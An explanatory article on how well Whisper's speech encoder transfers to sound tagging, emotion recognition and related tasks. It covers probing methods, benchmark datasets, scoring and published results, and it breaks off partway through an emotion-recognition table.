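# Do speech-recognition encoders such as Whisper's transfer to emotion recognition, audio tagging and other tasks?

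## What is a speech encoder, and how is its transfer to other tasks tested?

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each short stretch of time. Other programs then use these vectors instead of the sound. One widely reused encoder comes from Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech and released in 2022. Researchers have since used its encoder to recognise emotions, name everyday sounds, tell speakers apart and sort music by genre. Transfer is how well an encoder works for tasks it was not trained on. It matters because many audio language models, which take in sound and reply in text, process the sound with Whisper's encoder or one derived from it. Examples include Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 (*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, 2026).

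### One clip through Whisper

Whisper processes audio in windows of exactly 30 seconds, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. If a recording of someone talking while a dog barks lasts only five seconds, the software pads it with silence to fill the window. At 16,000 samples a second, the padded clip contains 480,000 numbers.

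The software then computes a log-mel spectrogram. It measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, which advances 10 milliseconds at a time, and takes the logarithm of each value. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The result is a picture 80 rows high and 3,000 columns wide. This step discards some fine detail of the waveform before any trained part of the network processes the clip.

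Two convolution layers then slide small filters along the time axis, each spanning three neighbouring columns. The second layer moves its filters two columns at a time, which halves the 3,000 positions to 1,500, or 50 a second. The network adds a code for each position's place in the window and passes the sequence through a stack of Transformer layers. In each layer, each position's vector takes in information from all the others, so the vector for one 20-millisecond step can reflect sound from anywhere in the 30-second window. The largest model has 32 Transformer layers, and each vector holds 1,280 numbers.

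Only the first 250 of the 1,500 output vectors cover the five-second clip. The rest cover padding, so anyone who averages the vectors has to decide whether to leave out the padding vectors.

For transcription, the vectors go to the decoder, a second stack of Transformer layers that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the encoder's output at every step. The decoder begins with markers for the language, the task (transcribe, or translate into English) and whether to include timestamps. If the window contains no speech, the correct output is a "no speech" marker. During training, the system compares each predicted token with the correct one and adjusts the weights of the decoder and encoder together. The encoder has no training target of its own. OpenAI supplied transcripts but no labels for sound events, as Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whisper-AT*,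 which describes a sound tagger built on Whisper.

Whisper's original training set held 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI had found online with transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired foreign speech with English text. OpenAI removed transcripts that looked like the output of other recognition systems, but it welcomed variety in the audio, including different rooms, microphones, speakers and background noise. It also kept the text mostly as people had written it, including punctuation. Many transcripts named the person speaking, so early versions of Whisper also produced speakers' names, which were nearly always wrong. To correct this, OpenAI briefly trained the model further on transcripts without names.

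Later versions of Whisper changed the data more than the design. According to OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* model card, that model was trained on 1 million hours of web audio with transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2. Its spectrogram has 128 bands instead of 80. OpenAI's *whisper large v3 turbo* cuts the decoder from 32 layers to 4, which makes transcription faster but doesn't change the encoder's depth.

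Whisper comes in five sizes. Encoder and decoder have the same number of layers and the same width.

| Size | Layers in the encoder | Numbers per vector | Parameters, encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 384 | 39 million |
| Base | 6 | 512 | 74 million |
| Small | 12 | 768 | 244 million |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 769 million |
| Large | 32 | 1,280 | 1,550 million |

The last column can be misleading because most transfer tests discard the decoder. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 88 million parameters for Whisper Small's encoder and 8 million for Tiny's. Whisper Small's encoder is therefore about as big as the standard "Base" versions of competing models.

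### The encoders it competes with

Most comparisons set Whisper against self-supervised encoders, which learn from audio without transcripts or labels. The oldest of the three usual ones is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Its training method hides about half of the time steps in a recording and teaches the network to pick the true content of each hidden step from among 100 decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. The models were trained on either 960 or about 53,000 hours of audiobooks. The Base model has 95 million parameters and the Large has 317 million. Both produce 49 vectors per second of audio, almost exactly Whisper's rate.

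In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sort short stretches of speech into clusters by acoustic similarity, then train the network to predict the cluster of each stretch hidden from it, rather than choose the right answer from several candidates. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) keep this task but mix noise or a second voice into some recordings, and the network must still predict the clusters of the original speaker's clean speech. They also expand the training data to 94,000 hours, adding podcasts, YouTube recordings and parliamentary debates to the audiobooks.

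Sound-event encoders come from a separate line of research that treats speech as one sound among hundreds. *BEATs* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cuts a spectrogram into patches, hides three quarters of them and trains the network to predict a code for each hidden patch. A separate network, the tokenizer, supplies the codes, and the researchers retrain it from the latest encoder after each round. *CED* (Dinkel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains small networks to reproduce the scores that a group of five larger ones gives to each clip. Both encoders are strong taggers of everyday sound, and neither was trained to transcribe speech, so comparing Whisper's encoder with them can help show what it might lack.

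### Ways to test transfer

In nearly every test, an experimenter runs labelled clips through the encoder and trains a new classifier, called the head, to predict the labels from the encoder's output vectors. Tests differ in how complex the head can be and whether the encoder's weights can change.

The simplest head is a linear probe. With the encoder frozen, the experimenter averages a clip's vectors over time (pooling) into one vector $\bar{h}$, then trains a single linear layer to compute a score for each class, $W\bar{h} + b$. The class with the highest score is the prediction. With 50 classes and vectors of 1,280 numbers, the probe has 64,050 parameters, compared with hundreds of millions in the encoder, so high accuracy is mostly due to the encoder's vectors. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Averaging discards the order of events, and a linear layer can only draw flat boundaries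 between classes, so the vectors might contain information that the probe can't use.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, stresses that the probe is trained separately from the original model. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could detect the barking dog from the output of Whisper's encoder even if the decoder did not use that information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and a probe could sometimes still read the property from the models. He also reports that probes recover much information from networks with random weights, so an untrained copy of the encoder is a more demanding baseline than random guessing.

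Then there is the matter of where to read. An encoder with 32 layers offers 32 sets of vectors, and the last set need not be the best for a given task. *SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark for speech encoders, made a standard of the weighted layer sum. If $h_t^l$ is the vector at time $t$ in layer $l$, the head receives

$$\tilde{h}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\, h_t^l, \qquad \alpha_l \ge 0, \quad \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l = 1,$$

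and learns the weights $\alpha_l$ along with its own, separately for each task. This tests whether the information is available anywhere in the stack. It is tempting to read the learned weights as a map of which layer holds what, but Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, found them unreliable for that purpose. The layer with the largest weight was not always the one that did best by itself, and a single well-chosen layer sometimes beat the sum.

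A larger head on the same frozen encoder can use order and more complex patterns. For example, Gong and colleagues compare a linear layer of 0.7 million parameters with Transformer heads of up to 40 million. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) argue that larger heads should be normal practice. In their view, very small heads favour needlessly big encoders, because they reward developers for putting complexity into the general-purpose encoder when it belongs in the task-specific head.

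The objection to a strong head is that it may do the recognising itself. Belinkov reports that some researchers want the most powerful head, or probe, available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors hold. Others, he reports, have shown that powerful probes can learn even randomly assigned labels, which is possible only by memorising. The argument for powerful probes also has a limit, because an encoder's output can't contain more information about a clip than the clip itself. With an unlimited head and unlimited data, the raw waveform would therefore do at least as well as any encoder. An encoder is useful because it makes information accessible to a modest head trained on a modest amount of labelled data, so tests have to set limits on both the head and the data.

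At the opposite extreme, the nearest-neighbour test trains nothing. *X-ARES* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 22 tasks across speech, everyday sound and music, uses it alongside a trained head. Each test clip gets the most common label among the training clips whose vectors are closest to its own. An encoder therefore does well only if the label is one of the main things that determine how close clips are to each other. An encoder might record emotion accurately in a few of its 1,280 numbers and still fail, because differences in the other numbers outweigh it. A linear probe can give those few numbers more weight and the rest less.

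Full fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights together with the head instead of keeping them frozen. It usually gives higher scores, and an engineer with one task in mind would often choose it. But it measures how good a starting point the encoder is rather than what its original vectors contain, because information missing from those vectors can appear during fine-tuning. The most informative comparison is therefore with the same network trained from random weights. Fine-tuning also takes more hardware. Yang and colleagues, who had 15 tasks to cover, reported that the official recipe for fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 Large uses four to eight graphics processors, compared with one for their frozen tests.

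These choices affect the scores a great deal, and sometimes change the encoders' ranking. Saying that Whisper "transfers" to a task means little without saying which layer and head were used and whether the encoder's weights were frozen or fine-tuned.

### The datasets and the scores

Five audio datasets appear repeatedly. The chance column gives the score expected from random guessing if all classes were equally common.

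| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Usual score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 2,000 five-second recordings of everyday sounds | 50 | Accuracy | 2% |
| AudioSet | About 2 million ten-second YouTube clips | 527, often several per clip | mAP | Under 1% |
| IEMOCAP | Conversations acted by 10 speakers | 4 emotions in most tests | Accuracy | 25% |
| CREMA-D | Actors speaking set sentences | 6 emotions | Accuracy | 17% |
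| GTZAN | 1,000 thirty-second pieces of music | 10 genres | Accuracy | 10% |

An accuracy of 70% means something very different on ESC-50 than on IEMOCAP, because their chance levels differ. In CREMA-D, actors speak the same few sentences in different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion. In IEMOCAP, whose usual four classes are neutral, happy, sad and angry, an angry speaker often says angry things, so a classifier that uses only the words can score above chance. Careful testers also hold out whole speakers so that the classifier can't benefit from recognizing a voice. Zaiem and colleagues train on nine speakers and test on the tenth, repeating this ten times. The number of classes also varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues list CREMA-D with five, which would raise chance to 20%.

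AudioSet has two training sets, a balanced one of about 20,000 clips and the full set of 2 million, and scores from the two are not comparable. The evaluation set can also change because its clips are hosted on YouTube, where videos disappear unpredictably. The *HEAR* benchmark (Turian, Shier and colleagues, 2022) avoids such data for this reason. Chen and colleagues reported a score of 48.6 for BEATs, while Dinkel and colleagues measured 46.6 on their own copy of the evaluation clips. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore come from the clips rather than the encoders.

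AudioSet clips can contain several sounds at once, such as speech, music and a dog. Researchers score taggers on AudioSet by mean average precision (mAP) instead of plain accuracy, because a tagger that marked all 527 labels absent for every clip would be more than 99% accurate. For each label, the tagger ranks the clips from most to least likely to contain the sound. Researchers then go down the list and, at each clip that does contain the sound, record the precision, which is the share of clips up to that point that contain it.

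| Rank | Dog bark present? | Precision | Music present? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 | No | |
| 2 | No | | Yes | 1/2 |
| 3 | Yes | 2/3 | No | |
| 4 | No | | Yes | 2/4 |
| 5 | No | | No | |

Average precision for dog bark is (1 + 0.67) / 2, or 0.83. For music it is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.50. The mean over the two labels, 0.67, is the mAP, which many papers multiply by 100. Every label counts equally, however rare it is. A random ranking's average precision for a label is roughly the share of clips that contain that sound, so with 527 possible labels and two per clip, chance would be about 0.4 on the 100-point scale. A score in the forties is therefore good on AudioSet but would be poor on ESC-50.

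### What training for text might do to everything else

Whisper's encoder might be expected to transfer badly. If two people say the same sentence, one cheerful and one in tears, the correct transcript is usually the same. An encoder that gave both recordings identical vectors could do its training task just as well, and the decoder would not have to ignore the difference. In the WavLM paper, Chen and colleagues write that speech recognition requires a network to "discard speaker characteristics and focus only on the content information". Yang and colleagues built their benchmark around self-supervised encoders partly because they considered the representations inside supervised models "not easily transferable to unseen tasks". Gong and colleagues report that engineers of noise-robust recognisers have commonly believed that a good recogniser should represent a sentence the same way whether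 or not music is playing behind it.

Chemudupati, Tahaei and colleagues (2023) make the opposite argument in *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations*. They acknowledge that Whisper's training tasks are all tied to language, but add that its mixture of training recordings should force the model towards a representation that generalises. Representing background noise may help the model transcribe speech in a crowded street, for example. Some of the training also requires more than recognising words, since question marks and exclamation marks depend partly on tone of voice, and windows without speech require the model to tell speech from everything else.

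The training objective scores the text the decoder produces, so it doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping details about the speaker's mood as long as the decoder gets the words right. The main pressure to drop information comes from the limited room in the encoder's vectors.

The training objective does not fully justify saying that the encoder "discards" information other than the words, but training on varied data does not guarantee that it keeps much of that information either. What it keeps may also depend on the kind of information. Background noise interferes with the words, so an encoder that represents it can make fewer transcription errors. A speaker's mood mostly doesn't change the transcript, so representing it may help less.

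## Can Whisper's encoder recognise everyday sounds?

Whisper's encoder can recognise everyday sounds once someone trains a small classifier on its output. Gong and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Whisper-AT, which adds sound labels to Whisper's transcripts without changing any of the original weights. They first tested how Whisper handles noise by mixing ESC-50's recordings of everyday sounds into clean audiobook speech at increasing volumes. Whisper's word error rate rose noticeably less than that of the other recognisers they compared.

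Whisper's encoder retains information about background sounds, although its robustness to noise is usually attributed to filtering them out. To test that explanation, the encoder was frozen and given ESC-50 clips with no speech mixed in, and a separate linear layer was trained on the output of each encoder layer to name the sound. An encoder that filtered out background sound should have done badly, but Whisper's gave the best accuracy of all the recognisers. In the others, accuracy fell in the deeper layers, possibly because speech information displaced everything else. A linear classifier on the time-averaged output of Whisper's deepest layer still named the right sound 87.0% of the time, where chance is 2%.

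Gong and colleagues see Whisper's large and varied training set as the main difference between it and earlier recognisers. But the difference in the deep layers may have another cause. A recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT usually has only a thin output layer above the encoder to turn each vector into a letter, so the output of the encoder's last layers must already be close to text. Whisper has a whole decoder for this, so its encoder's output need not be as close to text.

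### Four classifiers on one frozen encoder

The layer-by-layer probes also showed that some of the 50 sound classes were easiest to identify from middle layers and others from late ones. Gong and colleagues therefore built four heads of increasing complexity for the frozen Whisper-Large encoder, plus a smaller version of the most complex one. They trained the heads on AudioSet's small balanced set (AudioSet-20K), on the full set (AudioSet-2M) and on ESC-50.

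| Head | Parameters in the head | AudioSet-20K, mAP | AudioSet-2M, mAP | ESC-50, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer only | 0.7 million | 20.6 | 20.3 | 87.0% |
| Linear, weighted layer sum | 0.7 million | 25.7 | 32.4 | 90.2% |
| Temporal Transformer, weighted layer sum | 20 million | 32.1 | 41.0 | 91.0% |
| Time-and-layer Transformer | 40 million | 33.0 | 42.1 | 91.1% |
| Time-and-layer Transformer, narrowed | 7 million | 32.8 | 41.5 | 91.7% |

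Surprisingly, a hundred times more training clips brought no improvement in the top row, so the problem is not a shortage of labelled examples. A linear layer has evidently extracted all it can from the averaged last layer. With the weighted layer sum, a head of the same size gains 6.7 points from the extra clips. Much of the information needed for tagging is therefore easier to extract from the earlier layers than from the last one, and testing only the last layer with a linear probe will underrate this encoder.

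The temporal Transformer adds most of the remaining improvement. It replaces the linear layer and processes a sequence of short-term averages instead of one average for the whole clip. It can therefore respond to the order of events and to combinations of features that a linear layer can't express.

The weighted sum is still limited because it uses the same layer weights for every clip. If one sound is clearest in a middle layer and another near the top, fixed weights can't be ideal for both. The time-and-layer Transformer removes that constraint in the following steps.

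1. A ten-second clip produces 500 vectors in each of the 32 layers. The head averages every 20 neighbouring vectors, which leaves 25 per layer, each covering 0.4 seconds.
2. In the narrowed version, a linear projection shrinks each vector from 1,280 numbers to 512.
3. One temporal Transformer, with the same weights for all 32 layers, processes each layer's 25 vectors and produces a summary of the clip as that layer represents it.
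4. A second Transformer takes the summaries as a sequence running from the bottom of the encoder to the top. Its attention mechanism decides how much each layer counts, and it can decide differently for each clip.
5. A final linear layer turns the result into scores for the 527 AudioSet labels.

Choosing layers clip by clip makes the model more complex but scores only about one point higher than the fixed weighted sum (33.0 against 32.1 on the small set, 42.1 against 41.0 on the full one). The design's efficiency is a better reason to use it. The narrowed head needs less than 1% of the computation Whisper uses, so software that already transcribes a video can also label its sounds with almost no extra processing.

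### How much of the score belongs to the head?

A head with 40 million parameters can do much of the recognising by itself. Gong and colleagues' results provide a partial check, because they also put two of the same heads on two other frozen speech encoders, HuBERT X-Large (964 million parameters) and a version of wav2vec 2.0 Large designed for robustness.

| Frozen encoder | Linear head, weighted layers | Time-and-layer Transformer | Gain |
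|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large | 25.7 | 33.0 | 7.3 |
| HuBERT X-Large | 18.5 | 20.2 | 1.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, robust version | 18.1 | 20.2 | 2.1 |

The big head raised Whisper's mAP on AudioSet-20K by 7.3 points and HuBERT's by 1.7. All three encoders would have gained similar amounts if the improvement came from the head alone, so Whisper's vectors must contain useful information that HuBERT's lack or hold in a less usable form.

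The head's structure also matters more than its size. Gong and colleagues narrowed the time-and-layer Transformer to 128 numbers per vector, which left it with 0.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than the linear head. It still scored 30.0 on AudioSet-20K and 91.4% on ESC-50.

The results table doesn't include an untrained encoder. This matters because, as Belinkov warns in discussing probes, networks with random weights can pass on a surprising amount of information. HuBERT is a poor substitute for that control because it differs from Whisper in too many ways. It was trained on clean audiobooks with a different objective, and it takes in the raw waveform, while Whisper takes in a log-mel spectrogram, an input that dedicated sound taggers also use. Testing a Whisper encoder with random weights under the same head would show how much of the 33.0 comes from the spectrogram and the head together.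 Without that result, the table is good evidence that sound information is easier to extract from Whisper than from HuBERT, but weaker evidence that the information is there because Whisper was trained to transcribe.

The ESC-50 accuracies of around 90% also need some care, since later testers of frozen Whisper encoders have reported lower ones.

### How it compares with dedicated taggers

In 2023, Whisper's encoder, with its weights frozen, scored 42.1 on the full AudioSet, close to systems trained end to end for tagging. The systems that Gong and colleagues list for comparison include PANNs (43.9), a convolutional network; the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, or AST (45.9); and Audio-MAE (47.3), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of spectrograms.

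Fine-tuning closed part of the gap. With all its weights fine-tuned, Whisper-Large reached 45.7, level with AST, but it has 655 million parameters and AST has 87 million. Whisper-Small, which is about AST's size, reached 44.1. On ESC-50, fine-tuning made Whisper-Large slightly worse, at 90.0% against 91.7% for the best frozen result. This may be because ESC-50 has only 2,000 clips, too few to fine-tune 655 million weights well.

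Scores on the full AudioSet have risen slightly since then. The highest in late 2026 is 50.6, from *AD-Mamba* (2026), a tagger with only 49 million parameters that was trained to imitate first a convolutional network and then a Transformer. CED had reached 50.0 in 2023. *AudioFM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.2 for a self-supervised encoder from Google after fine-tuning. Whisper-Large therefore scores 8.5 points below the best tagger when frozen and 4.9 points below it when fine-tuned.

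Differences of a few tenths of a point among the top models mean little, because copies of the evaluation set vary. A rival encoder called AudioMosaic scored 49.2 on the 16,103 clips that Li and colleagues could still download, compared with its published 50.2. Whisper's deficit is too large for this variation to explain.

Whisper looks better against other encoders when all of them are frozen and given linear heads. Li and colleagues tested six self-supervised encoders this way on AudioSet-20K, all of them trained on AudioSet recordings without the labels. Their own encoder scored 31.2, or 35.0 with a normalisation step before the linear layer. Audio-MAE scored 13.9. EAT, which is an excellent tagger after fine-tuning, scored 1.1 without normalisation and 18.7 with it. In the other group's test, Whisper-Large had scored 20.6 with its last layer and 25.7 with its weighted layers. These results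 don't support a reliable ranking, because the two groups used different copies of the evaluation clips and different training recipes, and Whisper-Large is more than seven times as big as the others. Still, Whisper-Large's scores are in the middle of the range for these general-audio encoders, even though it was built for transcription.

The gap also appears in retrieval. In *GLAP*, Dinkel, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a system that places recordings and written descriptions in a shared space, so that a user can type "a dog barks while rain falls" and get matching clips. They tried five audio encoders with the same training recipe and chose Dasheng, a general audio encoder that learns by filling in masked sound. The scores below are mean average precision over the first ten results, multiplied by 100.

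| Encoder | Everyday sound (AudioCaps) | Music (MusicCaps) | English speech (LibriSpeech) | Chinese speech (AISHELL-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED-Base | 58.6 | 25.1 | 87.8 | 70.6 |
| Dasheng | 55.8 | 20.3 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| BEATs | 55.1 | 23.9 | 91.8 | 44.0 |
| Whisper-Base | 46.5 | 15.8 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| WavLM | 36.1 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 96.3 |

On everyday sounds, Whisper scores 9 to 12 points below the three general and sound-event encoders and 10 points above WavLM, the other speech encoder. The order is the same in Whisper-AT, where Whisper is behind the specialists but well ahead of self-supervised speech models. On music, Whisper is only slightly ahead of WavLM.

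Two details limit what we can conclude from the table. BEATs and CED were trained on AudioSet, the source of AudioCaps's clips, which gave them an advantage. The size of the Whisper model is also unclear. Dinkel and colleagues write that each encoder has about 90 million parameters, which fits the encoder of Whisper Small, but Whisper Base has only 74 million even with its decoder included. If they did use Base, the Whisper encoder was much smaller than the others.

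Dinkel and colleagues trained each encoder further from its public weights, so their result compares starting points rather than frozen vectors. *Fusion Embedding* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) describes the five encoders as frozen, which doesn't match the original account. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues also found that the ranking can reverse in a different system. When they connected frozen audio encoders to a frozen language model and tested retrieval, the share of searches with the right item in the top ten was 16 percentage points lower for a sound-event encoder than for one derived from Whisper. But the Whisper-derived encoder came from Qwen2.5-Omni, so it had already been part of a model that pairs sound with language.

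### Does Whisper use the noise it represents?

Gong and colleagues propose that Whisper carries all this information because it first represents the background sound and then transcribes the words conditioned on it. In an older technique, noise-aware training, engineers give the recogniser a description of the noise as an extra input. Gong and colleagues suggest that Whisper's encoder has learned to work out that description for itself.

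Their evidence comes from comparing the 50 ESC-50 classes on two measures. The first was how much each sound hurts transcription. They mixed it into clean speech at 20 decibels, where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, and measured how much word errors rose as the noise increased. The second was how well a linear probe on the encoder's last layer could identify the class when it was played alone. They measured this by the F1 score, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

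Sounds that the probe identified well tended to do less damage to the transcript. Some sounds were easy to identify and still ruined transcription, and Gong and colleagues point out that certain noises overlap so heavily with speech that no recogniser could withstand them. There were hardly any sounds that the probe could not identify but that did little harm. They conclude that recognising a sound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness to it.

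Fifty points on a graph are too little evidence for that claim. A sound that comes in short bursts, or stays within a narrow band of frequencies, leaves most of the words audible, so Whisper can still transcribe the speech. Such a sound also has a distinctive pattern that a probe can pick out. A steady roar across all frequencies would mask more of the speech and be harder for a probe to identify. These differences would produce the correlation even if the decoder ignored the type of noise. A low F1 score also doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder is missing information, because two classes may sound alike, and the probe will then confuse them however well the encoder represents both.

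Gong and colleagues add that larger Whisper models are more robust and better at audio tagging. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so this doesn't show which explanation is right either.

To test whether Whisper's decoder uses the encoder's information about noise type, an experimenter could remove the directions that identify it from the encoder's vectors, pass the altered vectors to the decoder, and count the word errors in noisy speech. If this increased errors more than removing unrelated directions did, it would show that the decoder uses that information. Gong and colleagues report no such experiment. They also don't claim that a robust recogniser has to represent noise, and they still recommend training for noise-invariance where data are scarce.

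There is some evidence that information about everyday sounds at least reaches Whisper's decoder. In *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models*, Ma, Liusie and colleagues (2023) tested the complete Whisper model on ESC-50 without any further training. For each clip, they computed the probability that the decoder assigned to the sentence "This is a sound of dog" and to the same sentence with each of the other 49 labels, then took the most probable as the answer. Whisper large-v2 was right 38.9% of the time.

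Much of the remaining error came from the decoder's bias towards certain words, regardless of the audio. Ma and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the probabilities until every label came up equally often across the test set, which raised accuracy to 65.4%. The correction uses no labelled examples, but it assumes that all classes are equally common, as they are in ESC-50. CLAP, a model trained on sounds paired with descriptions, scored 82.6% without fine-tuning on ESC-50.

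So the decoder's output depends on which sound is present, at least when the clip contains nothing else. It is still unclear whether this dependence helps the decoder transcribe speech in noise.

### Signs of noise and rooms in the vectors

Later work appears at first to contradict the idea that Whisper represents noise. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, studied a measure that developers use to judge systems that generate audio. Fréchet Audio Distance runs a set of real clips and a set of generated clips through an encoder and averages each clip's vectors over time. It then summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how the numbers vary together), and computes

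$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. A small distance means that the encoder places the two sets in much the same region.

Jeong replaced the generated clips with damaged copies of the real ones, from LibriSpeech and ESC-50, so that the distance would show how far each kind of damage moves an encoder's vectors. To compare six encoders, he took logarithms of the distances and divided them by each encoder's largest result in any test. For added noise, muffling and reverberation together, Whisper scored 0.147, the lowest of the six, and Audio-MAE scored 0.463, the highest. When Jeong reversed the clips or shuffled pieces of them, Whisper scored 0.495, more than twice any other encoder's score. He attributes Whisper's weak response to noise to speech-recognition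 training, which rewards representations that noise doesn't disturb. Gong and colleagues had set out to overturn a similar view.

The two findings are compatible. If noise shifts the vectors in only a few directions, the overall distance hardly changes, but a linear probe can still use those directions. A nearest-neighbour test can fail where a linear probe succeeds for the same reason.

Reverberation barely moved Whisper's vectors in Jeong's test, with a score of 0.14, but a linear probe could still predict it accurately from them. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) added simulated room echo to clean studio speech and trained a linear probe to predict the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. They drew the target times evenly between 0 and 2 seconds. Using the final layer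 of Whisper's encoder, the probe was off by 0.10 seconds on average for speakers who were not in the training data. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Whisper's vectors therefore record background sounds precisely, but in a part of the space too small to affect overall distances much. Gong and colleagues' term "noise-variant" is correct in that the vectors change with the noise, but misleading if taken to mean that noise greatly changes the distances between them.

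But this gives little support to the conditioning theory. Martel and colleagues ran the same probe on eight other encoders, and every one gave an $R^2$ of at least 0.87 for reverberation. The wav2vec 2.0 model reached 0.93. If encoders with quite different training all capture information about the room, robust transcription isn't needed to explain why Whisper's does too.

The encoders differ more on loudness. Whisper gave the best linear result of all nine, with an $R^2$ of 0.97, while wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM-Large scored about zero. These two scored so low because their software rescales every recording to the same average power before the network receives it, which erases the overall level. OpenAI scaled Whisper's input using one rule for the whole training set, as Radford and colleagues describe, so a quiet recording stays quieter than a loud one. Whisper could therefore do better than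 WavLM-Large on a task that depends on loudness for reasons unrelated to what either model learned.

### Did subtitles supply hidden labels?

A simpler explanation for why Whisper's encoder can recognise sounds is that some of its training transcripts named them. OpenAI supplied no separate labels for sound events, but people who write subtitles often add notes such as "[Music]" or "[Applause]", and predicting such a note is a form of sound tagging. OpenAI left most transcripts unchanged and kept some of the segments without speech, where these notes would be most common.

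Whisper's code shows that the model produces such notes. In a copy hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one function lists tokens to block during transcription to avoid "speaker tags or non-speech annotations", and its description gives a row of musical note symbols as an example. The filter would have little purpose if the model never produced these annotations.

*You were saying?* (Rossetto, 2022) analysed Whisper Small's transcripts of a large collection of web videos and found that the model often labelled musical passages "Music". Sometimes it wrote Russian phrases meaning "intriguing music" or "positive music". When someone spoke or sang over the music, it tended to write only the words. Rossetto infers that the training set included subtitled musical interludes, and that some Russian subtitlers had described the mood. A transcription model probably couldn't have learned these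 labels any other way.

Film subtitles show how rich these labels can be. *A dataset for Audio-Visual Sound Event Detection in Movies* (2023) describes just over 116,000 sound tags from closed captions. Of these, 20,817 are distinct, compared with 527 labels in AudioSet. About 11,000 of the distinct tags have two words, usually the sound and its source. The tags are accurate where they exist, but captioners leave most sounds unmarked and concentrate on those that matter to the plot. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such captions Whisper's training set contained.

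Hidden labels would explain several of the results above. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 never trained on subtitles, so this idea explains their low tagging scores just as well as the theory about noise does. It also fits another result from Ma and colleagues, who tested MMS, a recogniser with 1 billion parameters. Its transcribed training data came from readings of the New Testament, which would not have included labels such as "[Dog barking]", and its accuracy on ESC-50 was 2.4% after the correction, which is close to guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest instead that MMS failed because of its design, which differs from Whisper's in that it must tie each letter it outputs to a particular moment in the audio.

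Ma and colleagues also tried nine versions of the prompt on every dataset. If Whisper had learned its labels from captions, a label in brackets should work well. On acted speech with eight emotions, accuracy was 20.7% with the bare word, 33.1% with round brackets and 32.6% with square brackets. The full sentence "The speaker is feeling", followed by the emotion, reached 41.7%. Rewordings of that sentence ranged from 20.8% to 39.7%, so the choice of words matters about as much as the brackets. Ma and colleagues take the better result with full sentences as a sign that transcription habits don't fully explain the results. However, emotions are not the best test of the caption idea, because the notes in captions mainly describe sounds.

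Whisper's training captions almost certainly contain hidden labels for music. How much such labels contribute to the 33.0 on AudioSet is unknown, and they may contribute little for sounds that captioners seldom note, such as the ESC-50 classes mouse click and dripping water. One could check whether the classes Whisper recognises best are the ones that appear most often in captions. A cleaner experiment would train two recognisers on the same subtitled audio, with and without the sound notes, and put the same head on both encoders. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so outsiders would have to run this experiment on their own collection.

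## Can Whisper's encoder recognise emotion in speech?

Whisper's encoder is among the best available for recognising acted emotion, at least when a small classifier is trained on its output. There is less evidence on spontaneous speech, where every encoder does much worse. The broadest comparison, *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested ten frozen encoders on 32 emotion datasets in 14 languages. It compared Whisper large-v3 with nine self-supervised encoders: wav2vec 2.0 Base, two sizes each of HuBERT and WavLM, and four versions of data2vec, which learns to predict another network's output for hidden stretches of sound.

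Each test used only the vectors from the encoder's last layer. The classifier normalised them, passed each one through a linear layer of 128 or 256 units, set negative results to zero, averaged over time, and scored the emotions with a final linear layer. Whisper came first on 23 of the 32 datasets and in the top three on 30. WavLM-Large, the most consistent of the other models, was in the top three on 31.

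The scores below are unweighted accuracies. Each is the average of the accuracies for the individual emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Speech | Whisper large-v3 | WavLM-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | English, acted dialogue | 73.5% | 69.5% |
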